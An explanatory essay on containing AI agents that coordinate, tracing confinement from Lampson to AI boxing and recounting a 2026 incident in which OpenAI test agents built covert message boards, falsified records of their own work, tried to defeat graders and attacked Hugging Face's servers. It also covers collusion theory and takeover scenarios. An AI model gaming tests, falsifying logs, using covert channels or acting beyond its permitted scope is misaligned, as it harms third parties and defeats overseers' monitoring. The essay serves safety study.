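# Containing AI systems that coordinate with one another

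## What does it mean to contain an AI system, and what changes when there are many?

Containing an AI system means limiting what it can reach or change, in ways that hold no matter what the system tries to do. A simple example is running it on a computer that has no internet connection and holds nothing valuable. The idea is older than modern AI, and for most of its history people applied it to one program at a time. AI companies now run thousands of copies of the same model at once, and the copies can affect one another, which earlier work mostly did not address.

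The systems discussed here are agents, which keep working towards a goal, unlike a chatbot that answers and then waits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, observes the result, and repeats the loop until it reaches its goal or uses up its budget. In practice, an agent is a language model with tools, such as a browser or a command line on which it can run programs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers thirty widely used agents, including chat assistants with tools, agents for businesses, and agents that use a web browser. An agent's operator is the person or company that runs it and is responsible for what it does.

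An instance is one running copy of a model. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that because software is easy to copy, a developer can spread the vast cost of training over millions of instances. So "a thousand agents" often means a thousand copies of one model, each given a different task.

Training is one reason to run so many. A model attempts a task repeatedly, and an automatic process strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so running more attempts in parallel speeds up learning. This process has a well-known weakness called reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, for instance by looking up an answer it should have worked out. Testing also takes many copies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks in a technical report of August 2026.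 If three models each attempted every task ten times, that would make about 27,000 runs. The actual experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by outside evaluators to whom OpenAI gave access afterwards. In ordinary work, an agent with a large job can also start several more agents and give each one part of it.

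Each of these runs usually takes place in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. OpenAI gave every training or test run its own sandbox. The agent had a usable computer inside it, and controls outside it filtered network traffic. But few useful sandboxes are completely sealed. Programming tasks need software packages, so OpenAI kept a store of them on its own network, and many sandboxes used that same store.

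### Three safeguards

A shopkeeper who worries about theft can hire an honest cashier. The counterpart for AI is alignment, which means that the system's behaviour does not tend towards harm. The shopkeeper can also count the till against the receipts every evening. This is monitoring, which is meant to ensure that somebody notices harm. Or she can leave only a little change in the till and lock the rest in a safe that the cashier has no key to. This is containment, which keeps the loss small even if the cashier is dishonest and nobody catches the theft.

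A monitor for AI agents may be a person, a program or another AI model that reads what the agents do and raises an alarm. *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a definition that includes both human inspection of summary statistics and automated sweeps through very large records of activity. With thousands of agents, most of the reading has to be automated. Much of what a monitor reads is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts.

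OpenAI's plan for preventing a repeat of its 2026 incident also separates alignment training, monitoring and containment, and adds incident response. The first three deserve separate treatment because they fail for different reasons. Training can produce a model that is less well aligned than it looked. A monitor can miss something, or raise an alarm that nobody acts on. Containment is attractive because it does not depend on understanding the system's motives. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2016) therefore proposes it for testing artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human ability across the board), when nobody would yet know what the system wanted or could do.

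Containment makes an agent less useful, so operators allow some access to the outside, and each exception is a judgement about risk. OpenAI's rules varied by workload. Some runs had no internet or tools, while others had limited browsing or access to the package store.

### From Lampson's program to the AI box

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) set out the problem of containment for ordinary computer programs. Lampson imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data, for example to calculate taxes. The program might calculate them wrongly, or it might pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that a leak is harder to detect, because wrong calculations leave evidence in the results and a leak generally leaves none. He saw some hope of preventing leaks by technical means, but he knew of no general technical way to prevent wrong calculations short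 of certifying the program.

He then listed ways for the data to get out. The program can save a file where its owner can find it, or send the owner a message. There are also less obvious ways. The owner gets a copy of the bill for the service, so the amount can carry a little information. The program can also vary its load on a shared machine, which other programs running there can detect from the machine's performance. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel, one "not intended for information transfer at all". It may be slow and noisy, but any effect on performance can carry some information.

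Forbidding a program to call any other program would confine it, but Lampson judged this "quite impractical", since even a routine request to the operating system can leak information. Under his alternative, the customer has to trust the operating system, and any untrusted program that the confined one calls must be confined too. Someone then has to find every remaining channel and either block it or, with less effort, narrow it and accept a small leak. He conceded that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way of finding every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

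That concession matters for what operators do now. When they discover a hole, they usually apply a patch, which is a fix to the software, instructions or model of a system already in use. A patch closes the channel they found but may leave others open. Shared resources are a likely place for such channels. METR found that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's test were exchanging messages through the package store, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another. The store had become an unsanctioned channel, a means of communication between agents that the operator did not provide or approve.

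Lampson's problem reached AI through the philosopher David Chalmers, who raised the question of a "leakproof" singularity, meaning a runaway growth in machine intelligence that people could study without letting it out. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) recast this as the AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol for it. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he traced the problem back to Lampson and added his own example of a covert channel, in which an AI that controls a processor's cooling fan could use it to send Morse code. He thought secure long-term confinement was unlikely, but wanted to give researchers a little more time.

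Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom looked at a narrower design in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), an "Oracle AI" that only answers questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous, because a clever enough machine might use its answers to persuade the person reading them to do what it wants. By the time Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) drew up guidelines for building sandboxes, "boxing", "confinement" and "containment" had come to mean much the same thing, and the list of dangers included leaks, manipulation of people and cyberattacks launched from inside.

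Most of this work pictured one system in a box and one gatekeeper outside it. Lampson's earlier model was a little different, because a covert channel needs a receiver, and his could be another program on the same machine. In the AI box, the receiver was the human gatekeeper. If a thousand instances run side by side, each has 999 other possible receivers. *The AGI Containment Problem* accounts for this in one requirement, that tests running in parallel must have no way to communicate.

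### What operators take for granted

Many safeguards in use today treat each agent individually, even when there are a thousand of them. This is reasonable if the agents are separate, each can be judged by its own record, and each can be stopped alone. Any of these assumptions may fail when agents coordinate.

Developers build and test AI systems in isolation, as Hammond and colleagues complain, although the systems will interact in use. A test of a single agent measures what it can do with its own tools and knowledge, so it misses what the agent could do if another agent gave it a password. Keeping agents separate doesn't require stopping all communication between them. OpenAI trains its models to exchange information through an official collaboration tool, and holds that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. An operator can watch a channel that it provides and switch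 it off, but problems arise when agents are linked in ways the operator doesn't know about.

A monitor typically reads one agent's actions and chain of thought and decides whether that agent has done wrong. Suppose one agent mentions in a routine report where a password is kept, a second checks whether a login works, and a third copies some files that the login opens. The first two records look unremarkable, and the third makes sense only alongside them. Hammond and colleagues warn that a group may acquire capabilities or goals that nobody can attribute to any one member. Yampolskiy makes the same point about complex systems in general, where people can understand every part and judge it safe, yet still be surprised by how the parts interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control*, a call for research proposals, says that oversight designed for individual agents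 may not scale to large populations, and asks for tools that can trace a failure back through a chain of agents. The call suggests that existing tools are not yet good enough, though it is not a research finding.

The last assumption is that switching off an agent also ends its effects. Stopping an agent ends its run, but it does not remove a file the agent saved or recall a request that another agent has already taken up. Lampson required a confined program to have no memory from one call to the next, because a program with a memory can gather data now and hand it over later. A shared store can give a group of agents such a memory even if each agent starts with none. After stopping one agent, the operator has to work out which others read what it left. If nobody can tell, the only safe course is to stop them all, including those doing useful work.

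### The same wrong answer three times

Suppose three students hand in the same wrong answer. If they worked on it together, adjusting what they did to one another, they coordinated. That is acceptable if the teacher set the exercise as group work, but if it was an exam and they secretly agreed on the answer, it is collusion. Among AI agents, collusion means coordination that serves the agents' ends against the interests of the people they should be serving. If the students never communicated and had all learned from a textbook with a misprint, their behaviour is merely similar.

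Systems can coordinate without exchanging messages. Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. Two shops, for example, may each keep prices high because each sees the other doing so. Hammond and colleagues apply this distinction to AI but note that it may break down there, because the decisions of two systems can also align through a common cause. Instances of one model have a very large common cause, since they share everything they learned in training. A correlated failure occurs when many agents or monitors fail together because they share a model, a training history or an environment.

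The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Seating the students apart stops copying but doesn't correct the misprint. Similarly, better isolation between sandboxes can stop messages but can't remove a flaw that every copy carries. The teacher often can't tell from the answers alone which remedy is needed.

Agents can also fail by not cooperating when they should. Hammond and colleagues classify group failures by whether anyone wanted the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals agree. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but cannot act together. One of their experiments paired a model trained on American driving rules (pull over to the right for an ambulance) with one trained on Indian rules (pull over to the left). The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

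Conflict arises when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. The report's example is a test in which language models shared a resource, such as the fish in a lake. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

Hammond and colleagues define collusion as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Their real-world example comes from Germany, where petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. They take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude, though the evidence comes from prices rather than from inspecting the software. Such collusion could happen without anyone intending it, because an algorithm that learns from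 profit can discover that high prices are profitable when the rival's prices stay high too.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which may get worse as models become more capable, because these problems come from the agents' goals rather than a lack of skill. Agents can collude even if they are not rivals, when their interests align with each other but differ from what their operator wants. Copies of a single model are obvious candidates for this kind of collusion.

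## What happened when OpenAI's agents found one another in 2026?

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents used OpenAI's package store as a message channel, sending one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of one unreleased model, and no person had told any of them to do it.

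On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report covering May to July, and METR published a separate investigation. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the only detailed account of what happened in May is OpenAI's.

### Notes in the package store

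On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that relied on internet documents it could not open. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying for a long time, and left a file in the package store during a failed attempt to reach the internet through it. On 12 May, an agent in another run lacked a file for a task about proteins. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account for general readers, quotes the reasoning behind the note, in which the agent put the chance of success at "likely no".

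The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents could do this without hacking because the shared login OpenAI had given them to fetch packages also let them leave files. Reaching the internet was harder, but by 26 May agents had done it through a security flaw in the store, partly with the help of what they had read on the board. An OpenAI team saw some of this at the time, but the managers who dealt with the later trouble missed its significance.

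That trouble began on 26 June, when agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. By 4 July they were using it so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI closed the holes it knew of and rebuilt the store, which wiped the board. It restarted testing on 7 July, and a new board was running about a day later. The model behind most of what followed had been trained while the earlier board and the internet access existed, and OpenAI believes that training reinforced the habit of using improvised channels.

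### Stuck on an impossible test

ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to get a secret string, called the flag, which proves that it broke in. OpenAI uses the test to measure how well its models can hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block such work. Each agent was still instructed to use only its assigned flaw.

In many of the tasks, the assigned flaw doesn't lead to the flag. METR cites an estimate of 30 to 40% from the test's designers, who had not meant to include such tasks. OpenAI instead counts the tasks that none of its models had ever solved, which were 198 of the 898, or 22%. An unsolved task may just be very hard, so neither figure is an exact count of the impossible ones. But 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198, which is strong evidence that agents looked for another way because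 they were stuck. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to end up on the board, and OpenAI had given some agents far larger budgets than its customers can buy.

By early evening on 8 July, a few agents were passing messages through the rebuilt store. About five hours later, another agent, which had not seen those messages, found a separate way to post messages there. It had concluded that its own task was impossible and could see traces of other agents using the store, so it posted a request for ideas. Many more agents used this second board than the first. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Three hours after the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

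Only a few percent of the agents in these experiments took part, and most of them found the board while looking for a way around their task. The later figures on how many joined the attack apply to this self-selected group, not to the model in general.

Within an hour, one agent had suggested how to work out the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and another later confirmed that the method worked. Submitting that flag would have been enough to pass. However, agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. OpenAI says the agents did everything that followed "for no improvement on evaluation score".

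Agents that had already seen their flag described themselves as "poisoned" because they expected the imagined grader to find the flag early in their record and fail them. From then on, the group looked for a way to make a dishonest answer look honest. It worked on replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering the records of its own actions, and tampering with the grading. As far as METR could tell, none of these efforts had succeeded by 13 July.

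The agents had some success in falsifying records. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All were small, fairly obvious tests of the method, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts METR examined.

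### Assignments, mailboxes and signatures

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent posted that it had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget left. The founder decided to hand over its work and sent a file of notes. The new agent's reasoning shows it crossing off an inspection the founder had already done. The project could now continue after the founder's run reached its limit.

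The successor became the busiest organiser on the board. It reasoned that "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything", and it sent hundreds of assignments to named agents, which often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents that METR traced, nine had at some point received work that started with the successor. But the successor was far from being in command. METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and many agents picked their own work.

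Few of the messages gave orders. METR automatically classified about 37,000 messages as sharing information or ideas, 19,000 as questions and requests, and fewer than 4,000 as coordination. Agents specialised, with some searching for security holes or credentials and others handling communication. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams of what they called exact duplicates.

Nobody had designed rules for the board, so the agents made them up as problems arose. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none ever came. About five hours later a second agent, prompted by clutter on the main board, had the same idea, apparently unaware of the first attempt. This time others copied it, and mailboxes eventually held more than 19,000 messages.

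Agents also used a few words, such as HOLD, VETO and "owner", to manage shared work. In one case a file that a team depended on had vanished, and the agent that owned it had gone quiet. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked up how long an earlier agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later came back and thanked the teammate.

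On 13 July an agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Anyone could post on the board under any name, so agents responded by adopting digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. By the end of the day at least 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not who that agent was. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

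### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments the group wanted to run could crash the agent running them or destroy the program that agent was supposed to break into. The agent would then almost certainly fail its task, but others would still learn from the result. The successor assigned certain agents to recruit volunteers who had little budget left.

One agent agreed to an experiment that might crash its system, said it would report back, and was not heard from again. Within ten minutes, others were warning the board not to repeat the test. Another agent promised to sacrifice its target program, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter reminded it that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent wrote in its reasoning that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but it appears to have gone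 ahead.

METR describes this as altruism towards peers. The word fits some of the agents, who said outright in their reasoning that an experiment would help others and do nothing for them. But many of the volunteers also believed that they had already failed, so they expected to lose little by helping. "Our own utility maybe already near zero", one reasoned before agreeing to end its run early. Agents on the board often helped one another, but at least some limited how much they would risk to do so. One agent came up with a way for volunteers to send back information about the grading, and several others tried it at their own risk. The agent that came up with it removed it from its own work minutes before submitting, having decided that the danger to its score outweighed the benefit.

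### How coordination broke down

The agents often coordinated poorly. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and guessed in its reasoning that whoever did it was either reckless or malicious. In a message OpenAI quotes from the attack itself, an agent complained that another agent's traffic was blocking a shared queue and that its senders "ignored our pause requests".

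Bad theories also spread. The agents' systems sometimes reset for reasons the agents didn't understand. One agent announced, on thin evidence, that the resets followed a regular schedule, and it told a whole team to prepare for the next one. No reset came at the predicted time, and other agents quickly debunked the theory. They then built an automatic log of resets to collect better data.

The group still made progress. METR concludes that the agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. With hundreds of agents at work, a few wasted or wrecked runs barely set the group back.

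### The attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July the board's founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that held another model's attempts at a related test, and asked whether anyone had a login. The same day agents took over a program that somebody was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and it later served as a base for the attack. Modal's own systems were not breached. Hugging Face clarified that a Modal customer had left the program open to the internet without protection (Fortune, 2026).

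An agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. They belonged to ordinary users and had been lying exposed in public; OpenAI counts 14. The agent posted them to the board. Early the next morning it got one of Hugging Face's servers to hand over private data, and another agent repeated the trick and shared it. Up to that point about a fifth of the agents then on the board had taken part. The share now climbed steeply, and METR found that of 533 agents active during this period, over 90% joined. (The figure of about 700 is the total for the attack.)

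That afternoon an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems. It and a few others began assigning the rest to what they called lanes, each covering a part of the attack. In under 13 hours the agents went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of linked servers). METR estimated that about 60% of the traffic on the board was about the attack.

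The attack gave the agents little of what they were looking for. The successor assigned agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test, which would have let the group swap in easier programs. They found none, and the successor turned to other things. Then, at about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks that some outside process ended their runs, but doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of these treated the refusals as a fault in the service and waited for it to recover.

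OpenAI's list of the damage includes commands run on 41 Hugging Face servers, full control of at least one machine, stolen credentials, some internal data, and copies of four private code repositories. The agents also changed code in one private repository and proposed the change, but nobody accepted it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which draws on Hugging Face's later findings, adds an internal database and five customer datasets to the list. The names and files of those datasets suggested a link to test questions and solutions, so the agents seem to have been selective about customers' data even though their access went much further.

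When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that a swarm of AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, and it had reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI realised on 20 July that the agents were its own. According to a timeline that Willison compiled from OpenAI's talk at a security conference, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had picked up, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

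By then some agents had also attacked OpenAI, gaining administrator access to one of its research clusters on 19 July. In a separate run that day, agents using a different unreleased model regained control of the package store with material that earlier agents had left in it. That model had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so agents outside the group had benefited from the group's work.

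### The reasons the agents gave

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the test's solutions. But METR's investigators told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answer to any task and attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

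METR bases this on the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' attempts. An agent could give several reasons, and METR's AI classifier picked the scorer as the main one for around 60% of agents and solutions or attempts for roughly 30%. METR did not check the classifications closely, and it notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since another agent's attempt might also reveal how the scoring worked. METR's account fits the timing better, because the agents had the flags two days before the attack, but many were also hoping to find solutions.

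Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test, but that doesn't explain why they did so much for one another. Of the 100, 66 mentioned a general interest in shared resources or credentials, and 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. Many had no clear idea what they would find but expected to find something useful that they could share. Some noticed how far they had drifted from the original task. One of them reasoned, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

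Many of the agents said in their reasoning that hacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and METR found no case in which an agent decided it was part of the assignment. One agent acknowledged that it was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another case, in which an agent held back because its instructions didn't cover real companies' systems. A second agent, which had no more authority than the first, then posted the word GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation, and the objection disappeared from its reasoning.

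Some agents refused. METR describes one that saw another agent uploading malicious datasets, judged the activity malicious, and decided to stay out of it entirely. OpenAI quotes others that "walked away", including one that reasoned, "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Other agents refused only in part. One had a key that could have shut down or deleted Hugging Face's machines. It left them running but kept using stolen credentials. Another found that it could send email from the program on Modal and asked the board whether it could write politely to a dataset's owner to request access. A fellow agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and opened the way into Hugging Face's servers.

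So the agents had some sense of limits, and an objection from one could make another stop. But hardly any of them objected to the attack itself. An agent arriving on 11 July found hundreds of others already at work, and to object it would have had to go against all of them.

### An outlier or a warning?

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, a model that could persist for a very long time, and messages from peers that pulled agents away from their goal. The company also says its usual protections were missing. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate of such attacks can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT. An automatic reviewer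 that OpenAI offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

OpenAI does treat the incident as serious. In its shorter account, the company calls it a "warning shot" for the world as well as for OpenAI. The disagreement is about how much had to go wrong for the incident to happen, and therefore how easily something like it could happen again.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, has argued in a personal capacity that the incident was a major warning and might be the last one this clear. She compares it with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. In this case, more than a thousand agents worked on joint projects that continued after individual members were gone, and they aimed to defeat the grading altogether. Cotra thinks this is more than halfway from those earlier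 cases to a full AI takeover, by a route that starts with agents gaining control of the AI company itself. She expects that within about six months agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running inside a company without its knowledge. This forecast is about what agents will be able to do, and the rest of her scenario depends on several further steps, including hidden agents recruiting newer models and companies continuing to hand over more of their work to AI.

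Her worry about the next warning is easier to check against the record. In July, the agents put little effort into hiding from people because they were focused on an automatic grader. If they had been as concerned about human investigators, their work on falsifying records would also have helped them hide from those investigators.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has followed the incident closely, thinks that OpenAI sees the problem but treats it as a mostly ordinary matter of broken tasks and weak security that better engineering will fix. Mowshowitz's main objection is that the confluence was no coincidence. Impossible tasks will keep turning up in training and testing, because nobody can check every task at that scale. Developers deliberately make models persistent, and a persistent model with an impossible task looks for other routes, which is how the agents found the board. Mowshowitz accepts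 the hundredfold reduction but objects to treating protections of this sort as if they made the model itself better aligned. Mowshowitz considers the plan of action close to the best one could realistically expect from OpenAI, but doubts that correcting one bad behaviour after another will work for much longer.

This behaviour is hard to call "rare" given OpenAI's own chronology. Agents built a board in May, and after the repairs in July they built two more within hours of each other. The agents that built the second of those two did not know about the first. However, these cases are not independent, because they all happened at one company, around one package store, and mostly with a model that had trained while the May board was up. They show that the behaviour came back easily under those conditions, but they are much weaker evidence about other companies' models.

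The hundredfold reduction is OpenAI's best argument, and it would matter a great deal to a customer who runs one agent. It is less reassuring for an operator who runs tens of thousands. The same reduction in July would have cut the number of attackers from 700 to seven. Seven agents might have achieved very little, since so much of the attack depended on numbers and on agents being drawn in by what others were doing. But one agent's request for help started the board, and one agent found the credentials. METR did not examine whether the July attack belongs to a broader pattern, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

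## Why would separate AI systems act together against their operators?

No person told OpenAI's agents to work together, and OpenAI scored each of them on its own task. Separate systems can still act together against their operator in three ways. They can agree to it in messages. They can act alike without messages, because they are copies of one model facing the same situation. A goal or habit can also spread, either from one agent to another or from something in a shared environment to every agent that comes across it. All three probably played a part in July, and blocking messages would have stopped only some of what happened.

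### Agreement through messages

A stuck agent may need a file, a password or an idea that another agent has, so agents that can talk have a reason to help one another. They can also divide up work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a swarm of coordinating agents look for security flaws in software and compared it with independent agents that each had a fixed place to search. The agents in the swarm built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and moved to wherever the search looked easiest.

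The gain was smaller than this suggests. The swarm found about as many flaws as independent agents that processed the same amount of text, according to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026). Anderson expects coordination to matter more in a real attack, because a large group can do more before the defenders respond, and an agent that finds one weakness can tell others to look for similar ones elsewhere. Anthropic also found that coordination gets much harder when agents depend on one another's work, as they do in a large software project.

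Agents that make a deal need some reason to keep it. If one hands over a password today in return for a file tomorrow, no court will make the other send the file. The July agents largely avoided this problem because most of their messages shared or requested information, and the sender gives up little by doing either.

It is unclear when a set of agents exchanging messages has aims of its own. The philosopher Christian List, whom Franklin and Rachman (2026) interviewed in *Q&A*, says that to count as an agent, a system must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment in pursuit of them. A crowd flowing through a public space doesn't qualify, but a well-organised company can. By this test the July group looks closer to a company than to a crowd, since it kept shared records and ran projects that outlasted the agents that started them. It was loosely organised,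 though, since many members chose their own work. Anderson leaves open whether contact with the group made each agent behave worse, or whether the group is better thought of as a single agent that was less aligned than its members.

### Cooperation without an agreement

Agents may cooperate without promising anything if they expect to meet again. Suppose two agents have a joint scheme, and in each round an agent can either do its part or let the other down (defect). Each agent gets C per round as long as both do their part. An agent that defects gets D, which is more than C, but only once. Cooperation then ends for good, and each agent gets N per round.

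Whether defecting is worth it depends on how much the agent cares about later rounds. Let δ be the weight it puts on the next round compared with the present one. If δ is 0.5, a payoff in the next round counts for half as much as the same payoff now, and a payoff two rounds away counts for a quarter. Cooperating forever is then worth C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Defecting now is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

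δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

With D = 10, C = 5 and N = 0, the threshold is 5/10, or 0.5. At that weight, cooperating is worth 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on, which adds up to 10, the same as defecting. If the agent gives the future a weight of 0.9, cooperating is worth 50. At a weight of 0.2, it is worth only 6.25, so the agent defects.

The formula applies only if each agent can see what the other did and neither knows which round will be the last. If both knew, neither would have a reason to cooperate in the last round, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the start. An operator can also use the formula to find ways to break up a scheme. If the operator gave an agent 20 for turning the other in, the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The researcher Eric Drexler argues that operators can prevent collusion by arranging such conditions well.

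*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, is the classic demonstration that software can learn this kind of cooperation by itself. The economists had simple learning programs repeatedly set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to collude. They learned by trial and error which prices earned the most profit, and they consistently ended up charging more than they would have under competition.

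High prices alone might only have meant that the programs were bad at competing, so the economists forced one program to cut its price and watched how the other responded. The other program cut its price too, and over the next several rounds both gradually raised their prices again. The programs had learned to punish price cuts. The punishment was temporary, unlike the permanent collapse in the formula, but it still made cutting unprofitable.

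These programs were far simpler than a language model, and they played the same game hundreds of thousands of times. An agent taking a test usually has one run and then stops, so it has little future to consider, and the formula seems to predict that it would act in its own interest. But the payoffs change when an agent believes its task is impossible. Working alone then gains it nothing, so D is no higher than C, and the threshold drops to zero or below. Cooperation becomes worthwhile even for an agent that doesn't care about the future. This fits the finding that most of the tasks on the July message board had never been solved by any model.

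It doesn't explain why some agents risked their own runs to benefit the others. The sacrifice seemed small to them because they believed they had little left to lose, but they still needed a reason to make it. They must have given some weight to how the others did, or reasoned about the group as a whole.

### Why copies may need no bargain

Suppose you have to choose whether to cooperate with an exact copy of yourself in an identical room. The copy will reason as you do and make the same choice. With the numbers above, either you both cooperate and get 5 each, or you both defect and get nothing. You therefore both have reason to cooperate, even without promises, threats or any prospect of meeting again.

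Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Some say you should defect, because your choice doesn't cause the copy's choice and defecting gets you a better result whatever the copy does. An operator doesn't need to settle the dispute, because the practical risk depends on how the models actually reason. Copies may also do the same thing without considering one another. If a thousand instances are stuck on similar problems and can all write to one shared store, many may think of leaving a note there, and those that look for notes will look in the same place.

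The boards and mailboxes that different agents invented independently in July look like examples of this. But training may already have reinforced the habit, and we can't tell from the evidence which explanation is right.

Real instances of a model also have different tasks and read different things, and there is some randomness in what they write. Only a few percent of the agents in the July experiments joined the board. Copies can also work against one another. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic told several Claude agents to convert the same program to different programming languages. The agents tried to stop and shut down one another, and some escalated to sabotage with malware that copied itself. They could not all succeed, whereas in July one agent's success did not harm the others. Sharing a model makes agents likely to think alike, but whether this makes them allies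 depends on what each is trying to do.

### Would very capable systems side with one another?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn that AI could take over, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that very capable systems would coordinate even if they had different goals, because they could reason about one another's code to work out whether each would keep its side of a deal. People could not take part because they can't reason reliably about the code of such systems. Yudkowsky thought that if twenty superintelligences with different goals lived alongside humanity, the natural outcome would be for them to cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

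If he is right, an operator can't rely on one AI to check another. The checker and the system it checks could agree to deceive the operator and share the gains. This would start once the systems were very capable, which is also when people would most need the check.

Separate AI systems would have reason to act together against their operators only if each had goals that cooperating with the others would serve better than loyalty to people. An AI that checks the others' work and only wants the operator to know the truth would gain nothing by joining them. People also control many things an AI might want, at least at first, so the other systems would have to offer it a better deal than people do.

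Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that each system can predict what the others will do. Today's models are enormous arrays of numbers, and even their developers can't work out how a model will behave by inspecting them. The agents in the July incident could not reliably tell who had written a message, let alone prove that the writer would do what it said. Copies of the same model can partly get around this problem, because each can guess what another would do by considering what it would do itself. The argument therefore applies to copies sooner than to systems from different developers. The July incident and the pricing experiments provide little evidence about whether it holds for the systems he had in mind.

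### A habit learned in training

According to OpenAI, its agents thought to look for one another because of how they were trained. When its models practise teamwork through the official collaboration tool, cooperating helps them succeed, so training strengthens the habit. OpenAI believes that this habit carried over to tasks that each agent was meant to do alone, with the tool switched off.

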